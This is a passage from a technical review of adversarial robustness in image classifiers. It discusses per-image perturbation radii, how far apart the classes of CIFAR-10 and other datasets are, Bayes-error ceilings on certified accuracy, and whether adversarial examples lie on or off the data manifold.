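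On CIFAR-10, this raised the standard accuracy of an 18-layer network from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. On CIFAR-100, standard accuracy rose more, from 55.1% to 63.9%, and robust accuracy fell from 19.9% to 17.1%.

Balaji and colleagues explain the gain by saying that 8/255 is too large for some images. Their example is a training image of a bird whose ball also contains images of deer, though none from the training set. The wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes suggest otherwise. The method itself can't show which explanation is right, because it shrinks a radius whenever the current network fails, and the network may fail even if the other class is far away.

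*Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) replaces the trial attacks with a guarantee. If every pixel may vary by up to ε, arithmetic gives lower and upper limits for each unit, layer by layer, up to the class scores. The network is provably robust if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The gap between these two scores shrinks as ε grows, and the certified radius is the ε at which it reaches zero. A standard root-finding routine locates that radius in two to four steps. The method then trains the network to widen the gap there, which increases the radius, up to a preset maximum. A training step takes about 3.3 times as long as with a fixed radius.

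On CIFAR-10, with a maximum radius of 8.8/255 and a standard accuracy of 75%, the adaptive method's average certified radius was 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for the fixed-radius method. The advantage nearly vanished when Nurlanov and colleagues tuned both methods for the best combination of accuracy and average radius. The adaptive network then had a standard accuracy of 64.6% and an average radius of 41.2% of the maximum, compared with 62.8% and 40.7% for the fixed-radius network. The average can also be high when some inputs are unprotected. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticises the use of this measure with a different kind of certificate, and its experiments include settings that improve accuracy at large radii while putting less emphasis on hard images.

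Adversarial pruning keeps the fixed radius and changes the training data. It links any two examples with different labels whose perturbation balls meet, removes as few examples as possible to eliminate every link, and trains a nearest-neighbour or kernel classifier on the rest. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri credit the method to a 2020 paper by Yang, Rashtchian, Wang and Chaudhuri, and report that the resulting classifiers approach the highest possible robust accuracy as the sample grows. Pruning therefore accepts the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. On the narrowing spiral with ε = 0.05, it would remove examples near the centre, and the remaining examples would decide the labels there.

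### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support smaller radii for difficult images, though mainly as a training technique. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted each batch of CIFAR-10 images into 32 groups by the network's confidence in the correct label. Cutting the radius from 8/255 to 4/255 for the group with the lowest confidence raised standard accuracy by 1.06 percentage points and accuracy under two attacks at the full 8/255 by 0.47 and 0.41 points. Their method assigns radii from 4/255 to 12/255, with larger radii for images on which the network is more confident. The gains at 8/255 mean that the full perturbations had been hurting training on the low-confidence images, but they don't show that those images cannot be made robust.

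In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) singled out the images that a CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly but that an attack of size 0.8/255 can cause it to misclassify. Weakening or removing the perturbations of these images during training barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved standard accuracy. Weakening the perturbations of all other images sharply reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues note that some earlier methods give images near the decision boundary more weight and others less.

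Increasing the radius for every image has lowered standard accuracy far more than it has raised robust accuracy. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), switching to a radius of 10/255 partway through training lowered one leading method's standard accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised its robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one network on randomly chosen radii, including zero, instead of using a single radius or fitting one to each image. On CIFAR-10, a large network trained this way had 94.2% standard accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was 89.0% at a radius of 1/255, 69.4% at 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255. Reporting accuracy across the whole range lets users choose which radius matters to them.

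### Inputs near a border

The main objection is that an adversary is not limited by the local gap. On the narrowing spiral, the midway classifier scores 100% with local radii, but an adversary who can move inputs by 0.05 still defeats it on 44% of the data. Benchmarks continue to use a fixed radius, and at a radius of 8/255 the CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have robust accuracies of only 27% to 64%.

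Balaji and colleagues' own results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, show the cost. They compared their method with training at a fixed radius of 16/255, using attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class:

| Training of a 50-layer network | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Individual radii | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

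Individual radii are better against weak adversaries and worse against strong ones, so the choice depends on which adversary is realistic.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that some cost is unavoidable at a fixed radius r, even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. They assume that the data fill the whole input space and that the probability η of label 1 changes smoothly, so the result does not cover separated classes. Wherever η crosses 1/2, a classifier can ignore the crossing and accept standard errors, or follow it and expose inputs within r of the boundary. In the worst case, the smaller of these costs adds up to an error above the Bayes error of order

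r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ < 1,

and roughly of order r otherwise. Here β measures how smooth η is in its least smooth direction, and a small α means that many inputs have η close to 1/2. With β = 1 and α = 1/2 the exponent is 0.75, so halving the adversary's radius reduces this cost by only about 40%.

Defenders of local radii reply that the true label itself changes near a border. If an adversary moves an input from one arm of the spiral onto the other, a classifier that reports the second class is right about the moved input. Balaji and colleagues found that many images with small radii look ambiguous to people, and that a perturbation of 16/255 can visibly change their class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) considers requiring a constant label around every possible input. If those inputs form one connected region, they must all have the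 same label.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, build this reply into the loss while keeping a fixed radius. The usual robust loss compares the model's probabilities at x′ with the true probabilities at x. Theirs compares both at x′, so a model that gives the true probabilities everywhere has a loss of zero. Let C be the average, over all inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. If the loss measures an ordinary distance between probabilities, they prove that

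|usual loss − C| ≤ new loss ≤ usual loss + C.

Pushing the usual loss below C therefore raises the new loss, because the model becomes smoother than the true labeling. Pang and colleagues saw this in a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12. But if the true label never changes within ε, C is zero and the two losses are equal, so the reply applies only where another class lies within ε.

Even there, it does not cover every use. If an attacker alters a recording of a real object, the user still wants the object's label, whatever the altered recording resembles. Points between the arms of the spiral have no true label, because no data occur there.

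A system can also decline to answer near a border. Merkli and colleagues (2022), in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, train a model to be robust only where it is accurate and let it abstain where it is not robust. Combining such models with others in a single system raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255 from 26.2% to 87.8%, and standard accuracy from 97.8% to 98.0%.

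## How far apart the classes of real image datasets are

Whether an accurate and robust image classifier can exist depends on how close images of different classes come to each other. Measurements of this distance have led to opposite conclusions. Yang and colleagues found gaps between classes that are several times the usual perturbation radius. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, by Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun, gives an upper bound of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10, at only a quarter of the usual radius.

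### The closest images with different labels

For every image in four datasets, Yang and colleagues used an exact search to find the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distance in the maximum norm, so two CIFAR-10 images are within 2ε of each other only if all 3,072 values differ by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps. The fourth dataset, Restricted ImageNet, is a selection of ImageNet photographs in nine classes.

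| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap from a test image to a training image | Smallest training gap with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

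With the true labels, every gap between classes is wider than 2ε, so perturbation balls around images of different classes do not meet. The smallest training gap is 18 times 2ε on Restricted ImageNet, 3.4 times on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times on SVHN.

These figures leave out a few images. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and Yang and colleagues removed it along with a very noisy example. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog. With these duplicates included, the smallest gap is zero and neither dataset is r-separated for any positive r. The removal is reasonable because each duplicate pair forces only one error, which in Restricted ImageNet means three errors among 257,748 training images, or about 0.001%.

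The last column of the table shows a control experiment in which Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random. The closest pairs of differently labeled images are then nearer together, so the closest images in these datasets usually share a class. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the distance between those pairs still exceeds 2ε. If labels were random, the classes would overlap completely, and no classifier could get more than about 10% of new images right. A dataset can therefore pass the separation test even when its classes are not separated at all.

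Average distances on CIFAR-10 are even less informative. The nearest training image with a different label is on average 0.479 away with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones, so at this sample size the average distance mostly reflects how thinly the images are spread.

### Transport bounds computed on images

The smallest gap depends on a single pair of images, whereas the transport theorem uses all pairs to give the lowest robust error any classifier can have on a set of images. Bhagoji and colleagues computed this error for two classes at a time, with 2,000 training images of each. They listed the distances between all 4 million pairs, marked the pairs at most 2ε apart, and used a standard matching algorithm to pair off as many images as possible from the marked pairs.

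The two classes compared are numbers 3 and 7, which are the digits themselves in MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. In the maximum norm, the bound for CIFAR-10 stays at zero up to a radius of about 0.2, more than six times the usual radius. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it is almost always zero until the radius reaches 0.5. At that radius, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy.

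These results agree with the measured gaps. Half the smallest CIFAR-10 gap is 0.106, so the first conflict among all 50,000 training images appears at that radius. This radius is smaller than in the transport calculation because the full training set has ten classes and about 1.1 billion pairs with different labels, so a close pair is much more likely.

With the Euclidean norm, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the bound requires. Adversarial training stopped converging at radii above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Forcing accuracy down to 50% takes a much larger Euclidean radius on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, and Bhagoji and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. A simpler explanation is that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an MNIST image has 784, so equal differences per value produce about twice the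 Euclidean distance. CIFAR-10 images also vary in more ways, so a sample of 2,000 covers that variation more thinly.

### Why a sample can look separated when the classes touch

Suppose the data have intrinsic dimension k. The number of training images within a small distance t of a given input grows in proportion to n·tᵏ, where n is the size of the training set. The nearest image is at roughly the distance where this number reaches one, so

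typical distance to the nearest image ∝ n^(−1/k).

Halving the distance takes 2ᵏ times as many images, where k is the intrinsic dimension of the data. For k = 25, that is about 34 million times. Estimates of k for CIFAR-10 range from about 20, by Salvatore and colleagues, to about 28, by Prach and Lampert, which gives factors from about one million to 270 million.

The smallest gap in a dataset shrinks faster, because the number of pairs grows with the square of n. When the classes overlap, this gap is proportional to n^(−2/k), so halving it takes 2^(k/2) times as many images, or about 5,800 times as many for k = 25. In the control experiment with random labels on CIFAR-10, the smallest gap was 0.125. At this rate, it would take about 6,400 times as many images, or some 320 million, for the gap to fall to 2ε, and with fewer images even completely overlapping classes would look separated.

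A simple distribution shows how misleading a sample can be. Let inputs be spread evenly over a cube with 25 dimensions and sides of length 1. Inputs whose first coordinate is below 1/2 form one class and all others form the second, so the two classes touch along an entire face. Now draw 50,000 inputs, as many as CIFAR-10 has training images. The expected number of pairs with different labels that are at most t apart in the maximum norm is

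(n²/2) · t² · (2t − t²)²⁴.

The factor t² is the probability that the first coordinates lie on opposite sides of 1/2 and within t of each other. The last factor is the probability that the other 24 coordinates are all within t of each other. The expected number reaches one at t ≈ 0.27. A typical sample from these touching classes therefore has a gap of about 0.27, wider than the one Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

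At ε = 0.031, the transport bound computed from such a sample would be zero, but the true minimum robust error is 6.2%, because every input within ε of the flat boundary is vulnerable and no classifier with a different boundary does better.

Yang and colleagues argue that if the true classes are closer together than they appear in the samples, such close images must be rare, because none appear in the test sets. But close pairs can be rare in a sample even when many inputs lie close to the other class. In the cube, 12.4% of inputs lie within 2ε of a possible input of the other class, but the training examples are so sparse that a test set would almost never contain an input that close to a training example of the other class. We can infer from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that few new images fall within 2ε of a training image of another class, but not how many fall within 2ε of any image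 of another class that somebody could have taken.

Neither the measured gaps nor a transport bound of zero can rule out that the classes of photographs touch, but none of this is evidence that they do.

### A ceiling derived from blurred data

Zhang and Sun try to account for the space between the sampled images. Suppose that a random process, instead of an adversary, moves each input to a random point in its perturbation ball. This blurs the density of each class. In mathematical terms, the blurred density is the convolution of the class density with the uniform density on the ball. Write p_k for the density of class k multiplied by the probability of that class, v for the uniform density on the ball, and ∗ for convolution. The best possible accuracy on the blurred data is then

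∫ max_k (p_k ∗ v)(x) dx ≤ ∫ max_k p_k(x) dx.

The right side is the best standard accuracy. The inequality holds because the largest of several averages is never greater than the average of the largest values. Blurring therefore never lowers the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun tested this at a radius of 0.15 in the maximum norm. The Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons, an artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped classes in the plane, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on a second dataset, whose densities change more abruptly.

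Robust accuracy cannot exceed the best accuracy on the blurred data, because a classifier that is right throughout a ball is also right at a random point in it. If the gap between classes is wider than 2ε, the blurred classes do not overlap and this limit is 100%. Zhang and Sun also claim that robust training fits a classifier to the blurred data. That doesn't follow, because an adversary chooses the worst point in the ball, not a random one.

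The figure of 67.49% comes from a stricter formula that perturbs each input twice, first by the random blur and then by up to ε. It labels each point in the blurred data with its most probable class, then counts a blurred input as lost if the ε-ball around it contains more than one of these labels. For other inputs, it counts only the remaining overlap between the blurred classes.

As a result, it can give a ceiling that is too low. For example, if one class lies in a tiny interval around 0, the other lies in a tiny interval around 2.5, and ε = 1, a boundary at 1.25 classifies every perturbed input correctly, so 100% robust accuracy is possible. After blurring, one class fills the interval from −1 to 1 and the other the interval from 1.5 to 3.5. Blurred inputs between 0.5 and 1, and between 1.5 and 2, lie within 1 of points with the other label. These make up a quarter of the blurred data,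 so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%. The same error can occur whenever the gap between the original classes is between 2ε and 3ε.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, present the formula as the exact minimum error, which this example contradicts. They also study a weaker requirement that lets a classifier give a different answer on a small share of each ball, and prove that the ceiling rises with the share allowed.

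### Counting every uncertain input as lost

One of Zhang and Sun's theorems sets a different lower limit on the minimum robust error, which is the probability that an input's label is at all uncertain. An image that is a cat with 99% probability and a dog with 1% probability then counts as a full error.

The theorem depends on an unusual definition of robustness, which requires a classifier to be right for every label that can occur anywhere in the ball. In the example of two Gaussian classes with a mean of length 2, every input can come from either class, so the theorem gives a robust error of 100%. But under the usual definition, a flat boundary has a robust error of 15.9% at ε = 1.

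Zhang and Sun acknowledge that accuracy under standard evaluation, which uses the weaker definition, can exceed this limit. In their experiments on Moons, their network's certified robust accuracy is 84.24% under the weaker definition and practically zero under the strict one. This does not affect the 67.49% figure, which comes from the formula they designed for standard evaluation.

### The density estimate behind the ceiling

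To apply the formula to CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun need the density of each class, which is unknown. They estimate it with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each image and adds the bumps up. They set ε = 2/255 (about 0.008) in the maximum norm.

The smallest gap between CIFAR-10 classes is 27 times this radius, so there is no conflict between the images themselves, and the formula would give a ceiling of 100% if it were applied to them alone. The loss of 32.51% comes from the bumps, which assign probability to the space between the images.

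How much Gaussian bumps centered on images with different labels overlap depends on their width. If two such images are a distance D apart and each bump has standard deviation h, the best classifier for the two bumps has an error of Q(D/(2h)), where Q is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. Increasing h from a tenth of D to half of D raises this error from about three in ten million to 16%.

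In low dimensions, a large sample helps determine the right width. For a smooth density in d dimensions, the mean squared error of a kernel estimate typically shrinks as n^(−4/(d+4)). Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many examples in two dimensions, but more than 10²³¹ times as many in 3,072 dimensions. Round bumps also spread probability in all 3,072 directions, but photographs seem to vary in only a few dozen, so most images drawn from the estimate would look like photographs with static added.

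### The ceiling against later results

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists results for CIFAR-10 at the same radius and norm. STAPS and SABR are certified training methods, which train a network so that a program can prove its robustness. BRONet-L is a network with a limited Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 2/255 | Certified robust accuracy at 2/255 |
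|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| SABR | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| BRONet-L | 81.6% | 68.8% | not listed |

The certified results are almost five percentage points below the ceiling. BRONet-L's accuracy under attack is slightly above it, but that alone does not refute the ceiling, because a stronger attack might lower the score. BRONet-L's proven guarantee is much weaker, with a certified accuracy of 42.5% at a Euclidean radius of 108/255. A ball of that size contains the maximum-norm ball of radius 1.95/255.

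A more recent network, trained on random radii in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, exceeds the ceiling by more. It is above the ceiling even at 4/255, twice Zhang and Sun's radius, where its accuracy under attack was 69.4%.

Certified training methods have known weaknesses that could help explain their slow progress, which Zhang and Sun take as a sign that the data impose a limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that finding the exact worst case in a ball is NP-hard, so certified training relies on looser bounds. Training with tighter bounds has given worse results, apparently because they make the optimisation harder. Ordinary networks misclassify about a twentieth of unperturbed images, but the networks in the table misclassify about a fifth, which would limit their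 certified accuracy to about 80% even if the classes were far apart.

Certified accuracy has also improved through distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Melis and colleagues report the best certified results so far for ReLU networks on several benchmarks. Their method trains a network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher, and does up to 5.40 percentage points better than matching the teacher's internal features. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) finds that the gains from distillation are about as large as those from the best earlier advances in certified training. Gains from a change in training would be hard to explain if the data were limiting accuracy.

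### Images with uncertain labels

Zhang and Sun also cite evidence of overlap that does not depend on a density estimate. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and more than a third of the images received conflicting labels.

Most of this disagreement is slight. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* gives each image a score:

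label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people who chose the dataset's label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

The score is 0 if everyone chose the dataset's label and 2 if everyone agreed on a different label. If one person in 50 chose a different label, it is 0.04. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and only about 2% score above 0.7. Under the theorem that counts every uncertain input as lost, more than a third of the test images would be lost even with no adversary, although ordinary networks label about 95% of the test set correctly.

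Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure of overlap. People make careless mistakes on unambiguous images, which makes the overlap look larger than it is. Disagreement also doesn't measure how close the classes are, since everyone might agree on the labels of a cat picture and a dog picture that are less than 2ε apart.

Classifiers tend to fail on images whose labels are uncertain. The images that leading robust networks misclassify have an average label uncertainty score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* uses this tendency to improve the concentration measurements of Mahloujifar and colleagues, which did not use labels.

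The improved search looks for a region of images that has an average score of at least 0.17 and grows as little as possible when expanded by 8/255. For classifiers with an error rate of at least 8% on unperturbed images, it estimates that the highest possible robust accuracy is about 82%, compared with 90% when it ignores labels. The best network at the time reached 66%. The 82% estimate is not a proven limit, because the search may miss a region that grows less. The estimate also does not apply to classifiers that make fewer errors or make them on clearer images.

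The most ambiguous images account for few failures under attack. One robust network had a robust accuracy of 59.5% on all test images. When it abstained on the 2% of images with the highest scores, its robust accuracy on the rest was 60.4%. The 200 images it skipped therefore included about 170 of its roughly 4,050 failures, or about 4%. Most of the other failures must have a different cause, which could still be that classes lie close together even where the labels are clear.

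### Measurements that would settle the question

Collecting more random photographs would not show whether a real gap separates the classes. With an intrinsic dimension of 25, doubling the dataset shortens the typical distance to the nearest image by less than 3%, and 10,000 times as many images would shorten it by only about 31%. If a gap exists, the distance between classes should eventually stop shrinking as the dataset grows, while the distance within each class continues to fall, but no realistic dataset is large enough to show the difference.

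Researchers could find close pairs much faster by starting from a photograph of a cat and using a generative model to search for a realistic image within 2ε that people confidently call a dog. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius, 2ε is 16/255, and Balaji and colleagues found that a change of this size can visibly alter an image's class. To show that every classifier must have substantial robust error, researchers would need to find such pairs for a large share of images and show that both images in each pair are about equally likely to occur. The transport formula would then give the minimum error directly. For the data to force a loss of standard accuracy as well, the two images in many pairs would have to be no more than ε apart.

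Certified accuracy on new images is evidence in the other direction, because it proves that a classifier at least that robust exists. STAPS has a certified accuracy of 62.7% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so the lowest achievable robust error at that radius is at most about 37%, apart from sampling error in the test set. A certified accuracy above 67.49% would refute Zhang and Sun's ceiling. If a network's certified accuracy at 8/255, the usual radius, came close to the standard accuracy of ordinary networks, the classes of CIFAR-10 would have to be far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at that radius.

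## Whether adversarial examples lie on the data manifold

If a small change could turn a realistic cat picture into a realistic dog picture, the two classes would be close on the data manifold, and no classifier could be fully robust to changes of that size. Most attacks instead seem to leave the manifold and end at inputs that no camera would produce. A classifier could keep the original label for such inputs without losing any standard accuracy. If most attacks leave the manifold, interleaved classes cannot be the main cause of fragility.

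The two spirals are an exception. The shortest path from one arm to the other also leaves the manifold, because the gap between the arms contains no data. An off-manifold attack is therefore evidence against interleaving only if the attacked input is also far from the other class.

### What training leaves undetermined

A linear classifier shows why a network can be fragile off the manifold. Let its log-odds be w·x, where w holds the weights. For a training example x with label y = ±1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is

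gradient = −y · (1 − probability of the correct label) · x,

which is a multiple of x. If all training inputs lie in a flat subspace of 20 dimensions, every update stays in that subspace. The part of w perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts. These leftover weights have no effect on unperturbed inputs, but an adversary can use them. With 3,072 inputs and starting weights of typical size 1/√3072, a common choice, an attack at ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm can shift the log-odds by about 1.4 through the leftover weights alone. That reverses any prediction with a confidence below about 80%.

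In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue on similar grounds that off-manifold attacks arise naturally from the gap between the intrinsic and ambient dimensions.

### Letters with a known manifold

To check whether an adversarial example lies off the manifold, researchers need data whose manifold they know. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele built such a dataset, called FONTS. A program draws one of the letters A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it according to six numbers. Each image is 28 × 28 pixels, and the manifold is the set of all images the program can draw.

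They attacked networks trained on these images at ε = 0.3 in the maximum norm. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the nearest image that the program could draw with the same letter and font. The nearest image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because random noise would produce the same result. With the letter and font fixed, only six of 784 directions run along the manifold, so on average less than 1% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in them. A better test is to measure how often attacks succeed when they are restricted to the manifold.

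For that test, Stutz and colleagues attacked the program's settings instead of the pixels. Let z be the six numbers behind an image and dec(z) the image that the program draws from them. The attack looks for the change ζ that maximises

loss( g(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3.

The letter stays fixed, so the true label cannot change. The attack found on-manifold adversarial examples, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the image more.

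When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell with the test error. This makes sense, because an on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples near each training image lowered the test error further, especially when there were few images. More accurate networks were no more vulnerable to ordinary pixel attacks, whose success rate hardly depended on the test error unless the network had been adversarially trained.

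Adversarial training on pixels lowered standard accuracy on FONTS, but with roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data it matched the accuracy of ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues attribute the need for extra data to the off-manifold perturbations, because the network has to learn how to treat patterns that look like noise as well as the letters. The FONTS result supports the view that the trade-off comes from limited data, though FONTS is an easy case. On CIFAR-10, part of the accuracy loss remained even after Raghunathan and colleagues added many unlabelled images.

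Stutz and colleagues also reject the Tsipras distribution as evidence of a trade-off, because their definition of an adversarial example excludes inputs whose most probable label has changed.

### Curves that cross themselves

Each letter in FONTS has its own separate manifold, so the experiments cannot show what happens when classes touch. Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied classes that do touch in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. Their Squiggles dataset contains grey 60 × 60 pixel images of curves, and the task is to tell whether a curve crosses itself. Gradually bending a curve until it touches itself moves it from one class to the other without leaving the manifold.

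Most of Kindermans and Staats's experiments use curves that add up 300 sine waves with random strengths, frequencies and phases, 1,200 numbers in all. A program computes 100 points along the curve, joins them with straight lines, checks for a crossing and draws the image. The image depends only on the coordinates of these points, so the intrinsic dimension is at most 200 in an ambient space of 3,600 dimensions. Because the program can label any curve, they had unlimited, accurately labelled data.

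The boundary is hard to learn. A 34-layer network reached only 89.35% accuracy on new images when trained on about 33,000 images, and 97.95% when trained on 2 million. With 66 million training images, each used once, it reached 98.75%.

A pixel attack with a Euclidean size of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Kindermans and Staats then attacked the 1,200 numbers behind each curve and recomputed the true label afterwards. Of the nine attack sizes they tried, from 0.01875 to 4.8, the most damaging was 0.075, which still left accuracy at 94.8%. Larger attacks reduced accuracy less because they often produced a curve that was easier to classify.

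Perturbation sizes in pixel space and latent space are not comparable, but none of the latent attacks tried came close to doing as much damage as the pixel attack. The latent attack may have missed some errors because it follows the network's loss, which tends to push a curve towards the true boundary. Once the curve crosses that boundary, the network's new answer is correct. A search that avoided such crossings might find more mistakes.

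To measure how close each image was to the other class, Kindermans and Staats searched for the smallest latent change that altered its true label. About 6% of all images, but 53% of those the network misclassified without any attack, were within 0.01875 of the true boundary. Images on which a latent attack succeeded also tended to be near it. The pixel attack, however, succeeded almost regardless of this distance, even on curves with a large, obvious loop, so closeness to the boundary cannot be the main reason it works.

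### Filling in the space around the manifold

If the errors come from regions without data, adding data there should remove them. Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training, which moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 4.8. Under the same pixel attack of size 0.15, accuracy rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Most of the remaining errors were on images near the true boundary, much like ordinary mistakes.

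The success of noise training shows that a network can be both highly accurate and considerably robust on touching, entangled classes, given enough data. It does not by itself prove that the errors were off-manifold, because noise training smooths a network in every direction.

The method works less well in higher dimensions. Kindermans and Staats repeated the experiment with images of 120 × 120 pixels, where an attack needs twice the Euclidean size to change each pixel by the same amount:

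| Network and attack | 60 × 60 pixels | 120 × 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Ordinary training, strongest latent attack | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Noise training, pixel attack of size 0.15 | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| Noise training, same change per pixel (0.15 and 0.30) | 92.84% | 88.52% |

At the higher resolution, the network made fewer errors on the manifold but was less robust off it for the same change per pixel. Kindermans and Staats expect that the amount of data needed will keep growing, because the volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack. Noise training has also been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

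### Attacks that combine both directions

An attack may also move partly along the manifold and partly away from it. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* proves how the resulting errors add up. For a given classifier and Euclidean radius ε, let

- S be the standard error
- A(ε) be the error under any perturbation up to ε
- T(ε) be the error if the perturbed input must stay on the manifold
- N(ε) be the error if the perturbation must be perpendicular to the manifold
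- E(ε) be the share of inputs that resist perpendicular attacks up to ε and on-manifold attacks up to 2ε, but lie within 2ε of a manifold point that a perpendicular attack can fool.

The theorem is

A(ε) ≤ S + N(ε) + T(2ε) + E(ε).

It holds when ε is small enough that every point within ε of the manifold has a single nearest point on it. On the two spirals, this rules out any ε above half the gap between the arms.

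To see why the theorem holds, suppose an input x has an adversarial example x′ at most ε away, and let p be the manifold point nearest to x′. Since x is on the manifold, p is at most ε from x′ and therefore at most 2ε from x. If the classifier mislabels p, then p is an on-manifold adversarial example for x within 2ε. If it labels p correctly, the step from p to x′ is a successful perpendicular attack on p, and x counts towards E(ε) unless it already counts towards another term.

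The last term can be the largest. Suppose all inputs lie on a line segment of length 1 in the plane and have the same label, and let ε = 0.1. The classifier's boundary runs far from the segment except at 100 narrow, evenly spaced dips, which come within 0.05 of it and together cover 1% of its length. The standard error and the on-manifold error are zero, and a perpendicular attack succeeds on 1% of inputs. But every input is within 0.005 of a dip, so an adversary who moves the input slightly along the segment and then towards the boundary can succeed on all of them. A classifier can therefore make few errors in separate tests along and across the manifold and still not be robust.

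If no perpendicular attack works at all, E(ε) disappears as well, and

A(ε) ≤ S + T(2ε).

Training only against perpendicular perturbations might therefore remove most off-manifold errors without changing any label on the manifold. In one test, the data lay on a circle of radius 1, with one class on the left half and the other on the right. After this training, the perpendicular error at ε = 0.1 was zero and the error under unrestricted attack was 7.1%, below the bound of 13.7%. Most of that 7.1% is unavoidable because the classes touch at two points, and about 6.4% of the circle is close enough to them for an attack of this size to cross the boundary.

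### When overlap along the manifold slows learning

Reducing the dimension of the data to remove unused directions has not improved robustness as much as expected, which suggests that those directions are not the whole problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation that connects off-manifold fragility to interleaved classes. Their 2024 preprint, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, sets out the model and experiments.

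They use "on-manifold" and "off-manifold" more loosely than other researchers. They call features that vary a lot within a class "on-manifold" and features that vary little "off-manifold", though both occur in the data. In their example, wing length varies widely and usually separates birds from insects, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. A classifier must therefore also use a feature that varies little, such as whether the animal has a beak.

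In the formal model, each of d on-manifold features is spread evenly from −k to l − k for one class and from −(l − k) to k for the other. Both ranges contain the interval from −k to k. If a classifier uses only these features, the classes overlap by a share

ν = (2k/l)^d.

The preprint has k/l here, apparently in error. The off-manifold features have a smaller standard deviation (σ_off) than the on-manifold features (σ_on), but the classes' ranges on the off-manifold features never overlap. With all the features, a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

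The theorem covers logistic regression and linear networks with two layers, trained by gradient descent. The number of steps needed to bring the weights within δ of their best values is at least of order

ln(1/δ) for the on-manifold weights,

(σ_on/σ_off)² · ln(1/δ) for the off-manifold weights.

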